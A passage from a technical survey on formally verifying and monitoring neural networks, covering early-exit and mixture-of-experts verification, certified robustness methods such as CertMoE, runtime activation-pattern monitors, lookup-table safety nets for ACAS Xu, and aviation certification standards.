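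Elboher and colleagues suggest verifying other requirements by replacing the first condition, for example with "the control signal exceeds its limit". The second condition would then have to cover every class. Otherwise, if the network stopped early with an acceptable answer, the verifier could still report a violation at a later exit that never ran.

### One question per exit and rival class

The basic procedure loops over the exits and the rival classes. For each pair, the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN checks whether the rival can win at that exit without w having won at an earlier one. A network with two early exits, a last layer and ten classes needs 3 × 9 = 27 checks. The search stops at the first counterexample, but proving robustness requires all 27 checks.

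Two shortcuts reduce this number. At each early exit, the program first checks whether the probability of w stays above T for all allowed inputs. If it does, every input that gets this far stops here with the right answer, and the program can declare the network robust without examining the later layers. If it doesn't, the program checks whether the probability of w stays above 1 − T. Since the probabilities add up to 1, no rival can exceed 0.9 while w is above 0.1, so if this second check passes, the program can skip checking the nine rivals and go on to the next exit. Elboher and colleagues prove that both versions are sound and complete if the underlying verifier is.

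They also prove that the work can depend on the layers the inputs actually use. They call the layers that an input passes through its trace, and a trace is stable if all the allowed inputs share it. With a stable trace and at most k neurons per layer, the program has to consider at most

2^(k × number of layers in the trace)

activation patterns. For a network the size of those for ACAS Xu, with six layers of 50 neurons, the limit falls from 2^300 to 2^100 if all allowed inputs stop after the second layer. Nobody has to know in advance that the trace is stable, because the first shortcut finds out. The proof treats each pattern as a linear problem, though, and with more than two classes the probability threshold at an exit is not a linear condition. The theorem is therefore more convincing as a count of patterns than as a limit on computing time.

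### Faster proofs about a different network

Elboher and colleagues tested four networks on 100 images each, with five sizes of disturbance and a limit of 30 minutes per image. The average times for successful proofs were:

| Network | Parameters | Basic procedure | With both shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected (digits) | 1.5 million | 13 s | 1.1 s |
| LeNet (small colour photographs) | 0.6 million | 57 s | 7.3 s |
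| ResNet-18 (small colour photographs) | 11.2 million | 409 s | 43 s |
| VGG-16 (small colour photographs) | 33.8 million | no proofs | 1,532 s |

Finding counterexamples took slightly longer with the shortcuts, because the program makes the extra checks first.

Surprisingly, exits made verification faster than for the same networks without them. For ResNet-18, the proofs took 1.55 hours in total without exits and 0.37 hours with them. On a harder task with 100 classes and the smallest disturbance, the program proved robustness for 14 of 25 images in about an hour with exits, but reached a two-hour limit without them. Stable traces probably explain much of this speedup. The program could finish the proof at the first exit for 37 of the 39 robust images that left ResNet-18 there.

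The size of the speed-up is less certain. Alpha-beta-CROWN could not handle the nested conditions that exits require, so Elboher and colleagues split each check into smaller ones. They did much the same for the networks without exits to make the comparison fair, but acknowledge that this may not be the best way to verify those networks. Verifying them without splitting the checks might have been faster.

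Adding exits also changes the function the network computes, so a proof about the network with exits doesn't apply to the original. To rely on the proof, the developer has to ship the version with exits. By Elboher and colleagues' measure, the original was more robust than the version with exits but took longer to verify. Raising T increased accuracy, robustness and verification time. A developer may therefore have to accept a less robust network to get a proof.

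The measure itself needs care. Elboher and colleagues divide the number of proved cases by the number of proved and refuted cases, leaving out the undecided ones. They used it to compare two positions for a single exit in ResNet-18:

| Exit after | Accuracy | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 87.6% | 121 | 109 | 190 |
| Block 2 | 89.2% | 85 | 108 | 227 |

The measure gives 53 percent for the earlier exit and 44 percent for the later one, and the paper concludes that the earlier exit makes the network more robust. But the two exits have almost the same number of refuted cases, and the earlier exit's extra proofs are matched by fewer undecided cases. The earlier exit clearly makes the network easier to verify, but whether it also makes the network more robust depends on how the undecided cases would be resolved.

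### Where the choice of expert flips

An exit determines whether the computation goes on, whereas a router determines which parameters come next. The network that computes the distance between two numbers can be rebuilt with two experts:

router scores: s1 = x1, s2 = x2 + 0.2

expert 1: x1 − x2, expert 2: x2 − x1

Only the expert with the higher score runs. Each expert is correct on its own half of the square, but the constant 0.2 in the router puts the boundary between them in the wrong place:

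| Input (x1, x2) | s1 | s2 | Expert that runs | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.29) | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1 | 0.21 |
| (0.5, 0.31) | 0.50 | 0.51 | 2 | −0.19 |

Changing x2 by 0.02 moves the output by 0.4. The requirement y ≥ 0 fails wherever x1 exceeds x2 by less than 0.2, and an engineer who checked each expert on its own half would not find the fault.

In models that weight several experts by their scores, two experts that are tied for the last place have the same weight g, so when one replaces the other, the output jumps by

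g × (output of the new expert − output of the old one)

The jump disappears if the two experts agree at the boundary. Without the constant 0.2, the flip would occur on the diagonal, where both experts give 0, and the network would compute the distance correctly everywhere.

Where the output jumps, its rate of change has no finite bound. This rules out certifiers that rely on such a bound, including the formally verified one described earlier, unless the routing is known to stay fixed.

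### The score-gap test

A verifier can often show that the routing stays fixed. Let S be the set of experts chosen for the original input. Bound propagation gives a lower and an upper limit for each router score over all allowed inputs. If

lowest lower limit in S > highest upper limit outside S

then every chosen expert always beats every unchosen one, so all allowed inputs select exactly S. The test can use the scores before softmax, which doesn't change their order. Once it succeeds, the verifier can delete the other experts and treat what is left as an ordinary network, in which the weights of the chosen experts may still vary.

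For inputs within 0.1 of (0.8, 0.3), s1 lies between 0.7 and 0.9 and s2 between 0.4 and 0.6, so expert 1 always runs. y is then between 0.3 and 0.7, which proves y ≥ 0 for this region. For inputs within 0.2, s1 can fall to 0.6 and s2 can rise to 0.7, so the test fails. The choice of expert does change within this larger region, since the input (0.6, 0.5) selects expert 2 and gives y = −0.1.

The test can also fail when no flip is possible. If two scores are h + 0.1 and h, and h ranges from 0 to 1, their ranges overlap even though the first score is always higher. A better test bounds the difference between each chosen score and each unchosen score. Qwen1.5-MoE selects 4 of 60 experts, so this requires bounding only 4 × 56 = 224 differences per token and layer. The smallest difference should also exceed any rounding error on the machine that runs the network.

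The test is hard to pass because it must succeed for every token in every layer with a learned router. When Wang and colleagues perturbed short film reviews, more than half of the tokens in Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite switched to a different set of experts. For changes of that kind, the test would almost always fail for at least one token. It is more likely to succeed for very small changes to an image or a sensor reading.

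If the test fails, the verifier can treat each reachable choice as a separate case, much as it splits on a ReLU neuron. For each case, it assumes that a set S of experts wins, adds the inequalities that make this true, and tries to prove the requirement under them. For inputs within 0.2 of (0.8, 0.3), there are two cases. In the second, expert 2 wins, which requires x1 − x2 to be at most 0.2, so y lies between −0.2 and −0.1.

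The number of cases multiplies from layer to layer. Suppose that in each of Qwen1.5-MoE's 24 layers, three of the four selected experts are certain and three others compete for the fourth place. A single token then has 3^24, or about 280 billion, possible combinations. The verifier could avoid checking each one by using the lowest and highest outputs of any competing expert. In the example, however, these limits are too wide, at −0.9 and 0.9, because they don't account for expert 2 running only in a small part of the region. In a deep network, this loss of precision would build up from layer to layer, as it does with intervals.

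### Whether trained experts agree at the boundary

Flips matter less if the competing experts give similar outputs. Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues, in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* (2022), analysed this for two experts f1 and f2 whose outputs the router mixes smoothly. Where both have a weight of one half, the network's sensitivity to its input includes the term

¼ × |f1 − f2| × |r1 − r2|

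where r1 and r2 are the router's parameters for the two experts. The term is large if the experts disagree and zero if they agree. The analysis assumes that all experts run on every input, because a network that runs only the winner is not continuous.

They also showed that experts can make a network less sensitive than a single model. The sensitivity can be lower by a factor of √E if the data fall into E groups that share no directions, each group has its own linear expert, and the experts are equally sensitive. With other data, the experts can be worse than a single model.

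Puigcerver and colleagues compared an ordinary image network with one that had 32 experts in every second layer, two of which ran per token. On unaltered ImageNet photographs, the expert network misclassified 17.8 percent and the ordinary one 19.3 percent. The expert network remained more accurate over a wide range of attack strengths, even though the attacks changed many routing decisions. Under the stronger of two attacks, the change in the first expert layer reached about 0.5 on a scale from 0 (the same experts) to 1 (entirely different ones). The researchers suspect that the experts on either side of a routing boundary behave similarly. This would explain the result, but it is a hypothesis about average behaviour, and verification would require a limit on how much those experts disagree for every allowed input.

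There is also reason to doubt how well such attacks measure the robustness of routed networks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, attacked a network with four experts in three ways. They searched for image changes that mislead the whole network, only its experts or only its router, and then applied the changes to the whole network each time:

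| Target of the search | Images still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| No attack | 92.1% |
| Router | 54.7% |
| Whole network | 52.5% |
| Experts | 3.1% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the experts are much more vulnerable than the router. The more important lesson for testing, shown in the last two rows, is that an attack on the whole network can miss damaging changes. All the attacks had the same limit on the size of a change, so the search against the whole network could have found the changes that reduced accuracy to 3.1 percent, but it did not. A stronger attack program aimed at the whole network still reduced accuracy only to 14.3 percent. The favourable results of Puigcerver and colleagues also come from attacks on whole networks and may be too optimistic for the same reason.

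To make flips less harmful, Zhang and colleagues added a training penalty that applies when the second-ranked expert's output on an altered image differs from its output on the original. Compared with ordinary training on attacked images, this raised accuracy under the whole-network attack from 53.7 to 69.1 percent and lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 79.1 to 77.8 percent. The penalty keeps the second expert's output steady but doesn't make it match the first expert's, so a flip can still make the network's output jump.

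Their preprint also gives a formula for a certified radius, which divides the winning class's lead by a limit on how fast the output can change. The formula assumes that the router's weights change gradually, which is false for the networks in the main experiments, where only the top expert runs. The radius also appears to be twice as large as it should be. Suppose a single expert gives two classes scores of 0.9 and 0.1, and each score can change by at most 1 per unit of distance. The scores can meet at 0.5 after a distance of 0.4, but the formula gives a radius of 0.8.

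Other studies find that experts help under narrower conditions. Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Experts*, added expert layers to image networks and found consistent gains in robustness only when they also trained on attacked images. Some single experts were more robust than the routed network they belonged to. Running one of those experts on every input would also mean that a proof need not cover routing, but it would give up the reason for having several experts. Sun, Nittala and Burkholz (2026), in *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise*, prove that experts can filter out random noise, but they assume a linear model with nearly perfect routing. A verifier can't assume that routing is nearly perfect, because a routing error may be the fault it is meant to detect.

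### CertMoE

CertMoE is Wang and colleagues' two-stage method for language models with experts. It builds on Zeng and colleagues' majority vote over copies of a text with some words hidden.

The first stage looks at the routing in each expert layer. For every masked copy, the program counts how many tokens selected each expert and records the K experts with the highest counts. Let q be the share of copies in which an expert is among these K. The experts with the highest q form a pool, which for Qwen1.5-MoE on film reviews has 12 of the 60 experts. The program certifies the pool against changes to d words if

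(lowest q among the top K) − (highest q outside the pool) > 2βΔ

Here Δ is the share of copies in which at least one changed word stays visible, and β is the highest share of those copies in which an expert is selected, before or after the change. If the condition holds, the top K experts for the changed text are still in the pool. Wang and colleagues use a pool because requiring exactly the same K experts produced no certificates.

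In the second stage, the router may choose only experts in the pools, and the program takes the majority vote of this restricted network. It certifies the result if the winning class leads the runner-up by more than 2γΔ, where γ plays the same role for votes as β does for experts.

The final certificate covers the smallest number of words certified in any layer or in the second stage. If each of L layers has a failure probability of at most a and the second stage one of at most b, the probability that anything fails is at most

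L × a + b

Wang and colleagues allowed 5 percent for all the layers together and 5 percent for the second stage, or 10 percent in total.

They tested three models on 100 sentences from film reviews (the SST-2 collection) and 100 news items (AG News), hiding 20 percent of the words and using 500 copies for each confidence limit. Three attack programs then replaced or misspelled up to the certified number of words. A certificate counted as violated if any attack changed the vote:

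| Model and texts | Certified, masking alone | Certified, CertMoE | Violated, masking alone | Violated, CertMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE, reviews | 94% | 64% | 33% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, reviews | 89% | 44% | 39% | 9% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE, reviews | 94% | 38% | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, news | 89% | 78% | 10% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, news | 72% | 31% | 30% | 6% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE, news | 89% | 27% | 8% | 0% |

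The violated shares are shares of the certified texts. For Qwen1.5-MoE on reviews, 63 of the 94 certificates from masking alone survived the attacks, compared with 60 of the 64 from CertMoE. CertMoE therefore removed many bad certificates and few good ones. For Phi-3.5-MoE it removed more good ones, as surviving certificates fell from 60 to 38. The attacks found no violations among those 38, but by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as about 8 percent, and the attacks tried only some of the permitted changes.

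CertMoE helped less with a second masking method, in which another language model fills in the hidden words before the vote. For Qwen1.5-MoE on news, the violated share fell only from 17.9 to 17.3 percent.

### Is routing to blame for the false certificates?

The smoothing theorem does not assume a fixed path through the network, although Wang and colleagues argue that smoothing does and that masking alone therefore fails when routing changes the path. If a copy hides all the changed words, the router receives the same input as before and selects the same experts, so the copy's vote stays the same. The proof uses only this fact and a count of the copies in which a changed word stays visible.

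That count suggests a different cause. In a text of 20 words with 20 percent hidden, 16 words stay visible in each copy, so a single changed word appears in 80 percent of the copies. In the worst case, the change flips the votes of all those copies, and no model, with or without experts, can keep its majority with the other 20 percent. A certificate requires γ to be below 0.625, because the lead must be greater than 2γ × 0.8 and can't exceed 1.

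With two classes, as in the film reviews, even that is not enough. Let g be the share of votes that the winner gets, before the attack, from the copies that show the word to be changed. Even if the winner gets every vote from the other copies, its overall share is at most 0.8g + 0.2, so its lead is at most

2(0.8g + 0.2) − 1 = 1.6g − 0.6

The condition requires a lead above 1.6γ. A valid γ must be at least g, because the attack may take all of those votes from the winner. The lead is therefore always too small. The same holds for any text of two or more words with 20 percent hidden, because a changed word then stays visible in at least half of the copies.

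So with a valid γ, the formulas would have certified practically none of the reviews. The program certified up to 94 percent because it used the shortcut of Zeng and colleagues and estimated γ from the random copies. The routing stage uses the same Δ and has a similar problem with β.

Wang and colleagues didn't run the natural control, an ordinary language model without experts. If a third of its certificates also failed at 20 percent masking, routing could not be the main cause. Routing may well make votes more sensitive to single words, but the results don't show how much it contributes to the failures.

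The step from the restricted network back to the full one is also doubtful, because Wang and colleagues' proof treats the two as identical whenever the first stage succeeds. CertMoE certifies the experts that are most popular across a whole text, but the router chooses separately for each token. Suppose the router sends each token to one expert, and in a 20-token text it sends 12 tokens to expert A, 6 to B and 2 to C. If the pool consists of A and B, the first stage can succeed because the most popular expert is in the pool. The full network still runs C on two tokens, but the restricted network has to use A or B for them and may give a different answer.

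One of the paper's examples suggests that the two networks differ. In the review "it is like a poem", replacing "poem" with "anthology" changed the full network's vote. CertMoE certified the same review, and the attacks found no violation. If the two networks always agreed, that replacement would have violated CertMoE's certificate. Random variation in a close vote could also explain this.

The effect of the pool size points in the same direction. For Qwen1.5-MoE on film reviews, the results were:

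| Experts in the pool | Certified | Violated |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 64% | 6% |
| 24 | 69% | 45% |
| 36 | 84% | 48% |
| 48 | 93% | 41% |

With a larger pool, the first stage rejects fewer texts and the second stage must handle more possible choices of experts. Violations rose to more than 40 percent, whereas a valid second stage would have refused enough certificates to keep them within the 10 percent allowed. CertMoE apparently works as a filter that rejects texts with unsteady routing, and its success depends on choosing a good pool size with separate validation texts. An authority could use it to decide which inputs need more testing, but should not accept its certificates as holding with 90 percent confidence.

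Hiding most of the words would give a valid guarantee with γ set to 1, for any choice of experts and without a routing stage, but it would lower accuracy on film reviews.

### When other requests affect the answer

All the guarantees so far assume that a network's output depends only on its own input. But providers usually process requests in batches, and some expert models limit how many tokens each expert processes per batch. Puigcerver and colleagues describe an image model in which overloaded experts can skip tokens beyond their capacity. They tried to exploit this by searching for images that unbalance the load, but gained no significant advantage. They didn't test whether one user's images can push another user's tokens out of an expert.

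A limit on how many inputs an expert can process per batch can make an otherwise correct network violate a requirement. Suppose expert 2 in the two-expert network can process at most four inputs per batch. For the input (0.3, 0.8), the router selects expert 2 and y is 0.5. If four other inputs have already filled that expert, the network skips it and y is 0. The requirement "y is at least 0.4 if the inputs differ by at least 0.4" therefore holds when this input is processed alone but fails in the full batch.

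The network is then a function of the input x and the other requests b, so the requirement becomes

for every x in X and every b in B, ψ(f(x, b)) holds

where B is the set of all batches that the system may form around x. A proof that covers only X leaves out part of what determines the output. In a public service, B also includes requests from people who want to cause a failure, and nobody can list them in advance.

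To estimate a failure rate, engineers also have to test inputs in batches like those in real use, because a test that runs each input alone never fills an expert to capacity. If a program that uses smoothing processes all the masked copies of a text in one batch, these similar copies compete for the same experts. The copies can then affect each other's votes, although the confidence calculation assumes that the votes are independent.

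Engineers can avoid most of this by removing the capacity limit or processing safety-critical requests separately, and by fixing the order of additions so that rounding doesn't depend on the batch, as DeepSeek did. They can detect any remaining dependence on the batch by running the same inputs in many different batches and comparing the outputs bit by bit. But to rule it out, they have to show from the code that no step of the computation uses data from another request.

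## Watching activation patterns in operation

The methods described so far collect their evidence before a network goes into use, and for large networks this evidence leaves many allowed inputs uncovered. Engineers can accept that gap and use a monitor, a program that runs beside the network, to check each input as it arrives. The monitor warns when an input falls outside what the engineers have recorded or proved. The huge number of possible paths is less of an obstacle here, because the monitor only has to check the path each input takes. The system also needs a fallback for when the monitor warns.

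### Recording familiar patterns

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, built a monitor for image classifiers. After training, their program runs the network on the training images again. For each correctly classified image, it stores the on-off pattern of one layer near the output, with a separate list for each class. In operation, the monitor compares a new image's pattern with the list for the predicted class. It warns if every stored pattern differs from the new one in more than γ neurons, where γ is a small number the engineers choose.

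Suppose the list for "stop sign" contains 1100 and 1101, and a new image produces 1001. This differs from 1101 in one neuron, so the monitor warns if the tolerance γ is 0 but not if it is 1. A nonzero tolerance makes the monitor accept many patterns that never occurred in training. In a layer of 40 neurons, one stored pattern makes it accept 41 patterns when γ = 1 and 821 when γ = 2.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the network misclassified 119 of every 10,000 validation images (images kept out of training). The percentages that Cheng and colleagues report work out as follows:

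| γ | Warnings | Errors caught | False alarms | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 (69%) | 684 | 37 |
| 1 | 201 | 44 (37%) | 157 | 75 |
| 2 | 60 | 19 (16%) | 41 | 100 |

With γ = 0, the error rate among accepted images is 0.40 percent instead of 1.19 percent. This is an improvement, but the rate is still far higher than aviation allows. With γ = 2, the error rate is 1.01 percent.

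They also monitored the stop sign class in a network that classifies German traffic signs, using the 21 of a layer's 84 neurons that most affected the result. Raising γ from 0 to 3 cut the share of images with warnings from 32.9 to 4.6 percent and raised the share of warnings that corresponded to real errors from 10 to 55 percent. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 240 images, in which case the 55 percent is 6 out of 11 warnings.

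Cheng and colleagues argue that such a monitor is relatively easy to certify because it warns only when a pattern really is unlike any in the records. This is true, but the network may still have classified the image correctly, as it had for two-thirds of the MNIST warnings with γ = 2. The error and false-alarm rates are not guaranteed. Engineers choose γ by trying values on validation images, so the rates will hold in operation only if the images there resemble the validation images. A monitor can still help when they don't, because developers can see from a sudden rise in warnings that conditions have changed.

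### Familiar patterns with wrong outputs

The absence of a warning is even less informative. The faulty network from the discussion of test coverage computes y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + 3 ReLU(x2 − x1). A monitor that has recorded the activation patterns of the passing tests (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2) accepts the input (0, 1), where the network violates the requirement, because that input has the same pattern as (0.1, 0.2).

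Tolerance can also hide a fault. In the three-neuron network, the third neuron switches on only in the small corner where the output may be too high. If this neuron is off in every pattern the monitor has recorded, the monitor will warn in that corner with γ = 0 but not with γ = 1.

*Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) records the range of each neuron's values instead of whether it is on. The method sorts the training images of each class into groups with similar values, then stores every neuron's lowest and highest value in each group. Each group's ranges form a box, and the monitor warns if a new image's values lie outside all the boxes for the predicted class. In the faulty network, neuron 2 never exceeded 0.1 in the recorded inputs, so its value of 1 at (0, 1) would trigger a warning. Boxes also work for networks with smooth activation functions, which have no on-off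 patterns.

But a box treats each neuron separately. For y = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) with the requirement y ≤ 1.5, recording (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives each neuron a range from 0 to 1, so the monitor accepts (1, 1), where y is 2. A shape called an octagon would exclude this input because it also limits the sums and differences of pairs of values. Henzinger and colleagues tested octagons on MNIST, and the octagons took 121 seconds. Boxes in four layers took 2 seconds, detected more and raised fewer false alarms than octagons in one layer.

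Their experiments tested whether a monitor detects objects from classes the network was not trained on. They trained networks on some of the classes in four image collections (digits, clothing, small colour photographs and traffic signs) and used the remaining classes as novelties. The network can only output classes it was trained on, so every novelty the monitor accepts is an error.

The results depended on tuning. With five known and five unknown digits, enlarging the boxes by 9 percent removed all false alarms, but larger boxes also let in more novelties. The researchers got this value from the test results, which a developer can't do for novelties that haven't appeared yet. They acknowledge that a value inside a box doesn't show that the image belongs to the class, and suggest running another detection method in parallel.

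### Later monitors and routed networks

Later monitors require less computation and are less sensitive to harmless variation. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), an overview, describes versions that store patterns as strings of bits and count the differences between them directly. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) widens the records so that changing a training input by up to a set amount never causes a warning.

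*Prophecy* (2025) describes a tool that learns rules about neuron activations from correctly and incorrectly classified examples. For a new input, the tool counts how many rules of each kind apply and reports "correct", "incorrect" or, if the counts are equal, "uncertain". A "correct" result is a prediction learned from data and can be wrong.

The hardware monitor in *TERMon* (2026) tracks only eight numbers, including the network's confidence and the share of zeros after the first layer's ReLU. This makes it light enough to run on small devices, but it discards most of the activation pattern. In the two-neuron example, the share of zeros is one half on both sides of the diagonal, so it doesn't show which neuron is on.

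A monitor for a mixture of experts could record which experts the router selects. Recording complete paths through the network would probably cause constant false alarms, because there are far too many paths for the records to cover. Checking each layer separately is more practical but requires many checks. Qwen1.5-MoE has 24 expert layers, so a text of 100 tokens requires 2,400 checks. If one check in 1,000 gives a false alarm, a text of that length causes 2.4 false alarms on average. Some layers of DeepSeek-V4 select experts by a hash of the token, so their selections would give no information about whether the context is unusual.

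### Proving a class for a whole pattern

A verifier can turn a familiar activation pattern into a guarantee about every input that follows it. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) uses patterns to define the set of inputs that a requirement covers. For each class, a partial pattern requires a neuron to be on if it was on for at least a share δ of the class's training images, requires it to be off if it was on for at most a share 1 − δ, and leaves the other neurons free. The requirement is then that the network assigns class c to every input that follows the pattern for class c.

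In the faulty two-neuron network, the partial pattern "neuron 1 on" covers half the square. There y = x1 − x2, so y ≤ 1 holds throughout that half. By comparison, the inputs within 0.1 of (0.8, 0.3) in each coordinate cover only 4 percent of the square. For "neuron 2 on", a verifier would find the violation at (0, 1). A system could therefore use the network when neuron 1 is on and something else the rest of the time.

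The difference is much greater for images. In one example, changing the pixels of a training image of a 1 by at most 0.2 each can make the network classify it as an 8, so any provable ball around that image must have a radius below 0.2. New images of the same digit usually lie much further away. On MNIST, such balls around the training images covered none of the test images, while a provable pattern covered up to 84 percent.

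Choosing δ involves a trade-off. Added up over all ten digits, the counts that Geng and colleagues give for the 10,000 test images are:

| δ | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Cases of an image following another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 97.5% | 208 |
| 0.99 | 78.2% | 24 |
| 0.95 | 29.2% | 1 |
| 0.90 | 7.8% | 0 |

A lower δ puts more neurons on the lists, which makes the region smaller and easier to prove but leaves more images without a guarantee.

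The last column matters because the proof shows which class the network gives, and that class may be wrong. If every input that follows the pattern for 1 provably gets class 1, then an image of a 7 that follows this pattern is provably misclassified. Geng and colleagues show an image labeled 7 that follows their verified pattern for 1. They present it as an example of imperfect data, and the label may well be wrong, but the proof can't show whether it is.

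For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, they combined patterns with balls and could verify balls up to 10 times larger. This guarantee covers only altered images that still follow the pattern, so it is weaker than ordinary local robustness at the same distance. In operation, a monitor has to check the pattern exactly, because the proof doesn't apply if even one listed neuron differs. This monitor therefore cannot use the tolerance γ that reduces false alarms in the design of Cheng and colleagues.

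*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) continues this line of work and argues that researchers have concentrated on larger networks and neglected what to prove. This is a fair criticism of local robustness. But a requirement written as a list of neurons applies only to one trained network, and an expert can't judge whether it makes sense. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) instead derives requirements from the behaviour of existing algorithms. If a suitable algorithm exists, engineers can check these requirements against their own knowledge and reuse them for other networks.

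### A lookup table behind the network

For ACAS Xu, the right answers were already on file, in the table that the networks were meant to replace. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, use the table both as the requirement and as the fallback:

1. Before deployment, engineers divide the space of possible encounters into boxes whose corners are neighbouring entries in the table.
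2. For each box, a verifier checks that the network gives only advisories that the table gives at the corners. If all corners say "strong left", the network must say "strong left" everywhere in the box. If some say "weak left", it may say either.
3. The boxes that fail, together with their table entries, form the "safety net".
4. In flight, a conventional program checks whether the current encounter lies in one of these boxes. If it does, the system uses the table, and otherwise it uses the network.

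The in-flight check is simple because it compares distances and angles, not neurons. All the difficult work happens before flight. DeepPoly, a fast bound-propagation program, took about 15 minutes, and exact verifiers, including Reluplex, took another 48 to 63 hours on the boxes it left undecided. For the two networks that Damour and colleagues chose, the failed boxes take up about 4 kilobytes, compared with 4 gigabytes for the original table.

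These proofs cover only part of the system's task. Damour and colleagues fixed both aircraft's speeds and assumed that vertical separation was already lost, which left 304,000 boxes to check. Including all the speeds in the table would give about 36.8 million, or 121 times as many. They argue that the chosen speeds are the worst case most of the time and that slower aircraft get similar advisories, but this isn't a proof for the other speeds. If the remaining boxes were equally hard to check, they would take eight to ten months on the same computer, so the full proof looks feasible with several computers.

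Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, avoid verifiers altogether. Working at the German Aerospace Center with simplified, open-source relatives of the system, they run the networks on every grid point in the table and store each point where the answer is wrong:

| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in total | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
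| Share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Memory for stored corrections | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

A current flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory, so both would fit. The method works with any network, however its neurons switch, because a worse network just needs more corrections. But Christensen and colleagues guarantee the right answer only at the grid points, and in flight the program replaces each encounter with the nearest grid point. The horizontal grid has 41 values for the direction of the intruder. If they are evenly spaced, the direction can be off by up to 4.5 degrees, which at a distance of 10,000 feet moves the intruder almost 800 feet to the side. The boxes of Damour and colleagues also cover the space between the points. Christensen and colleagues add that the full system would need a much larger table.

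Both designs show that single advisories agree with the table. However, advisories that pass such checks can still lead to a collision over a whole encounter, as Bak and Tran found for the earlier networks.

### What the system falls back to

The table is an unusually good fallback because it covers every encounter, so switching to it unnecessarily does no harm. The network is used only to save memory. Most networks do a job that no conventional component can do, so their fallback is a cautious action, such as slowing down, refusing to answer or calling a person.

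Such actions can do harm, so false alarms matter. Suppose a car's camera takes 30 images a second and its monitor has the lowest false-alarm rate from the MNIST experiment, 41 in 10,000. The monitor would raise about seven false alarms a minute, and a car that braked hard each time would endanger the traffic behind it. Requiring ten warnings in a row before the car reacts would delay the reaction by a third of a second, in which a car at 100 kilometres per hour travels 9 metres. This requirement may not remove many false alarms either, because consecutive images are so similar that a false alarm on one will often recur on the next.

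The safe action can also depend on the situation. Stopping is usually safe for a delivery robot on a pavement, but an aircraft can't stop in flight, and a chatbot that refuses an urgent medical question may leave someone without help. An attacker who knows how the monitor works can cause warnings on purpose, for instance by sticking an unusual pattern on a road sign. Engineers therefore have to show that the fallback is safe even when it takes over often and at the worst moment.

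## What certification rules ask for and what the evidence can supply

Aviation authorities judge a learned component, together with any monitor and fallback, by how much harm its failure could do. Aviation has the most detailed scale for rating that harm and the most developed plans for approving neural networks. Carmakers and the EU's general AI law take different approaches, and developers have proposed a looser kind of safety argument for large language models.

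### Failure-rate targets and assurance levels

For large aeroplanes, European and US guidance sorts failures by their effect and sets a highest acceptable probability for each. The effect also determines the design assurance level, which The Air Current describes as the rigour that development requires:

| Effect of the failure | Highest probability per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | 1 in a billion | A |
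| Hazardous: serious injury or death of a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major: much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| None | no limit | E |

The figure of one in a billion comes from a rough calculation. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one in 10 million hours. Authorities assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically, so they allowed each to occur once in a billion hours.

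Engineers can calculate whether hardware meets such targets. If a pump fails once in 100,000 hours and a second, independent pump can take over, both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The same calculation doesn't work for two copies of a program, because both fail on the same input, and nobody can test a program for billions of hours. DO-178C therefore attaches no failure rate to software. Its levels prescribe how thoroughly developers must specify, review, trace and test a program, and the authority accepts this work in place of a measured rate.

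A trained network doesn't fit this arrangement, because its parameters can't be traced to requirements and structural coverage is nearly meaningless for it. Regulators therefore need other evidence that its developers took care.

### Learning assurance

According to Aviation Today (2021), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) saw the main challenge as guaranteeing that a network trained on samples also performs adequately on new data. EASA's answer is learning assurance, which requires developers to provide enough confidence that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the network meets its requirements, generalises to new inputs and is robust.

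Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, set out the steps. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, down from the requirements to the code and up again through the tests. Learning adds a second V, which makes a W:

1. Engineers write the requirements for the network.
2. They collect and label data, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
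3. They choose the performance measures, the candidate architectures and the training software.
4. They train several networks and pick the best one on the validation set.
5. They evaluate this network on the test set and pass its failures to the safety assessment.
6. They convert it to run on the aircraft's computer.
7. They check the converted version's accuracy, running time and memory use.
8. An independent check confirms that the data match the requirements and that the developers used them correctly.

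Cima and colleagues warn that trying several networks on the test set can invalidate the result. Suppose 20 networks each misclassify 3 percent of all inputs, and their errors are independent. Each has about a 5 percent chance of classifying 100 test images correctly, so the chance that at least one does is about 62 percent. A developer who picked that network would report no test errors, even though its true error rate is 3 percent.

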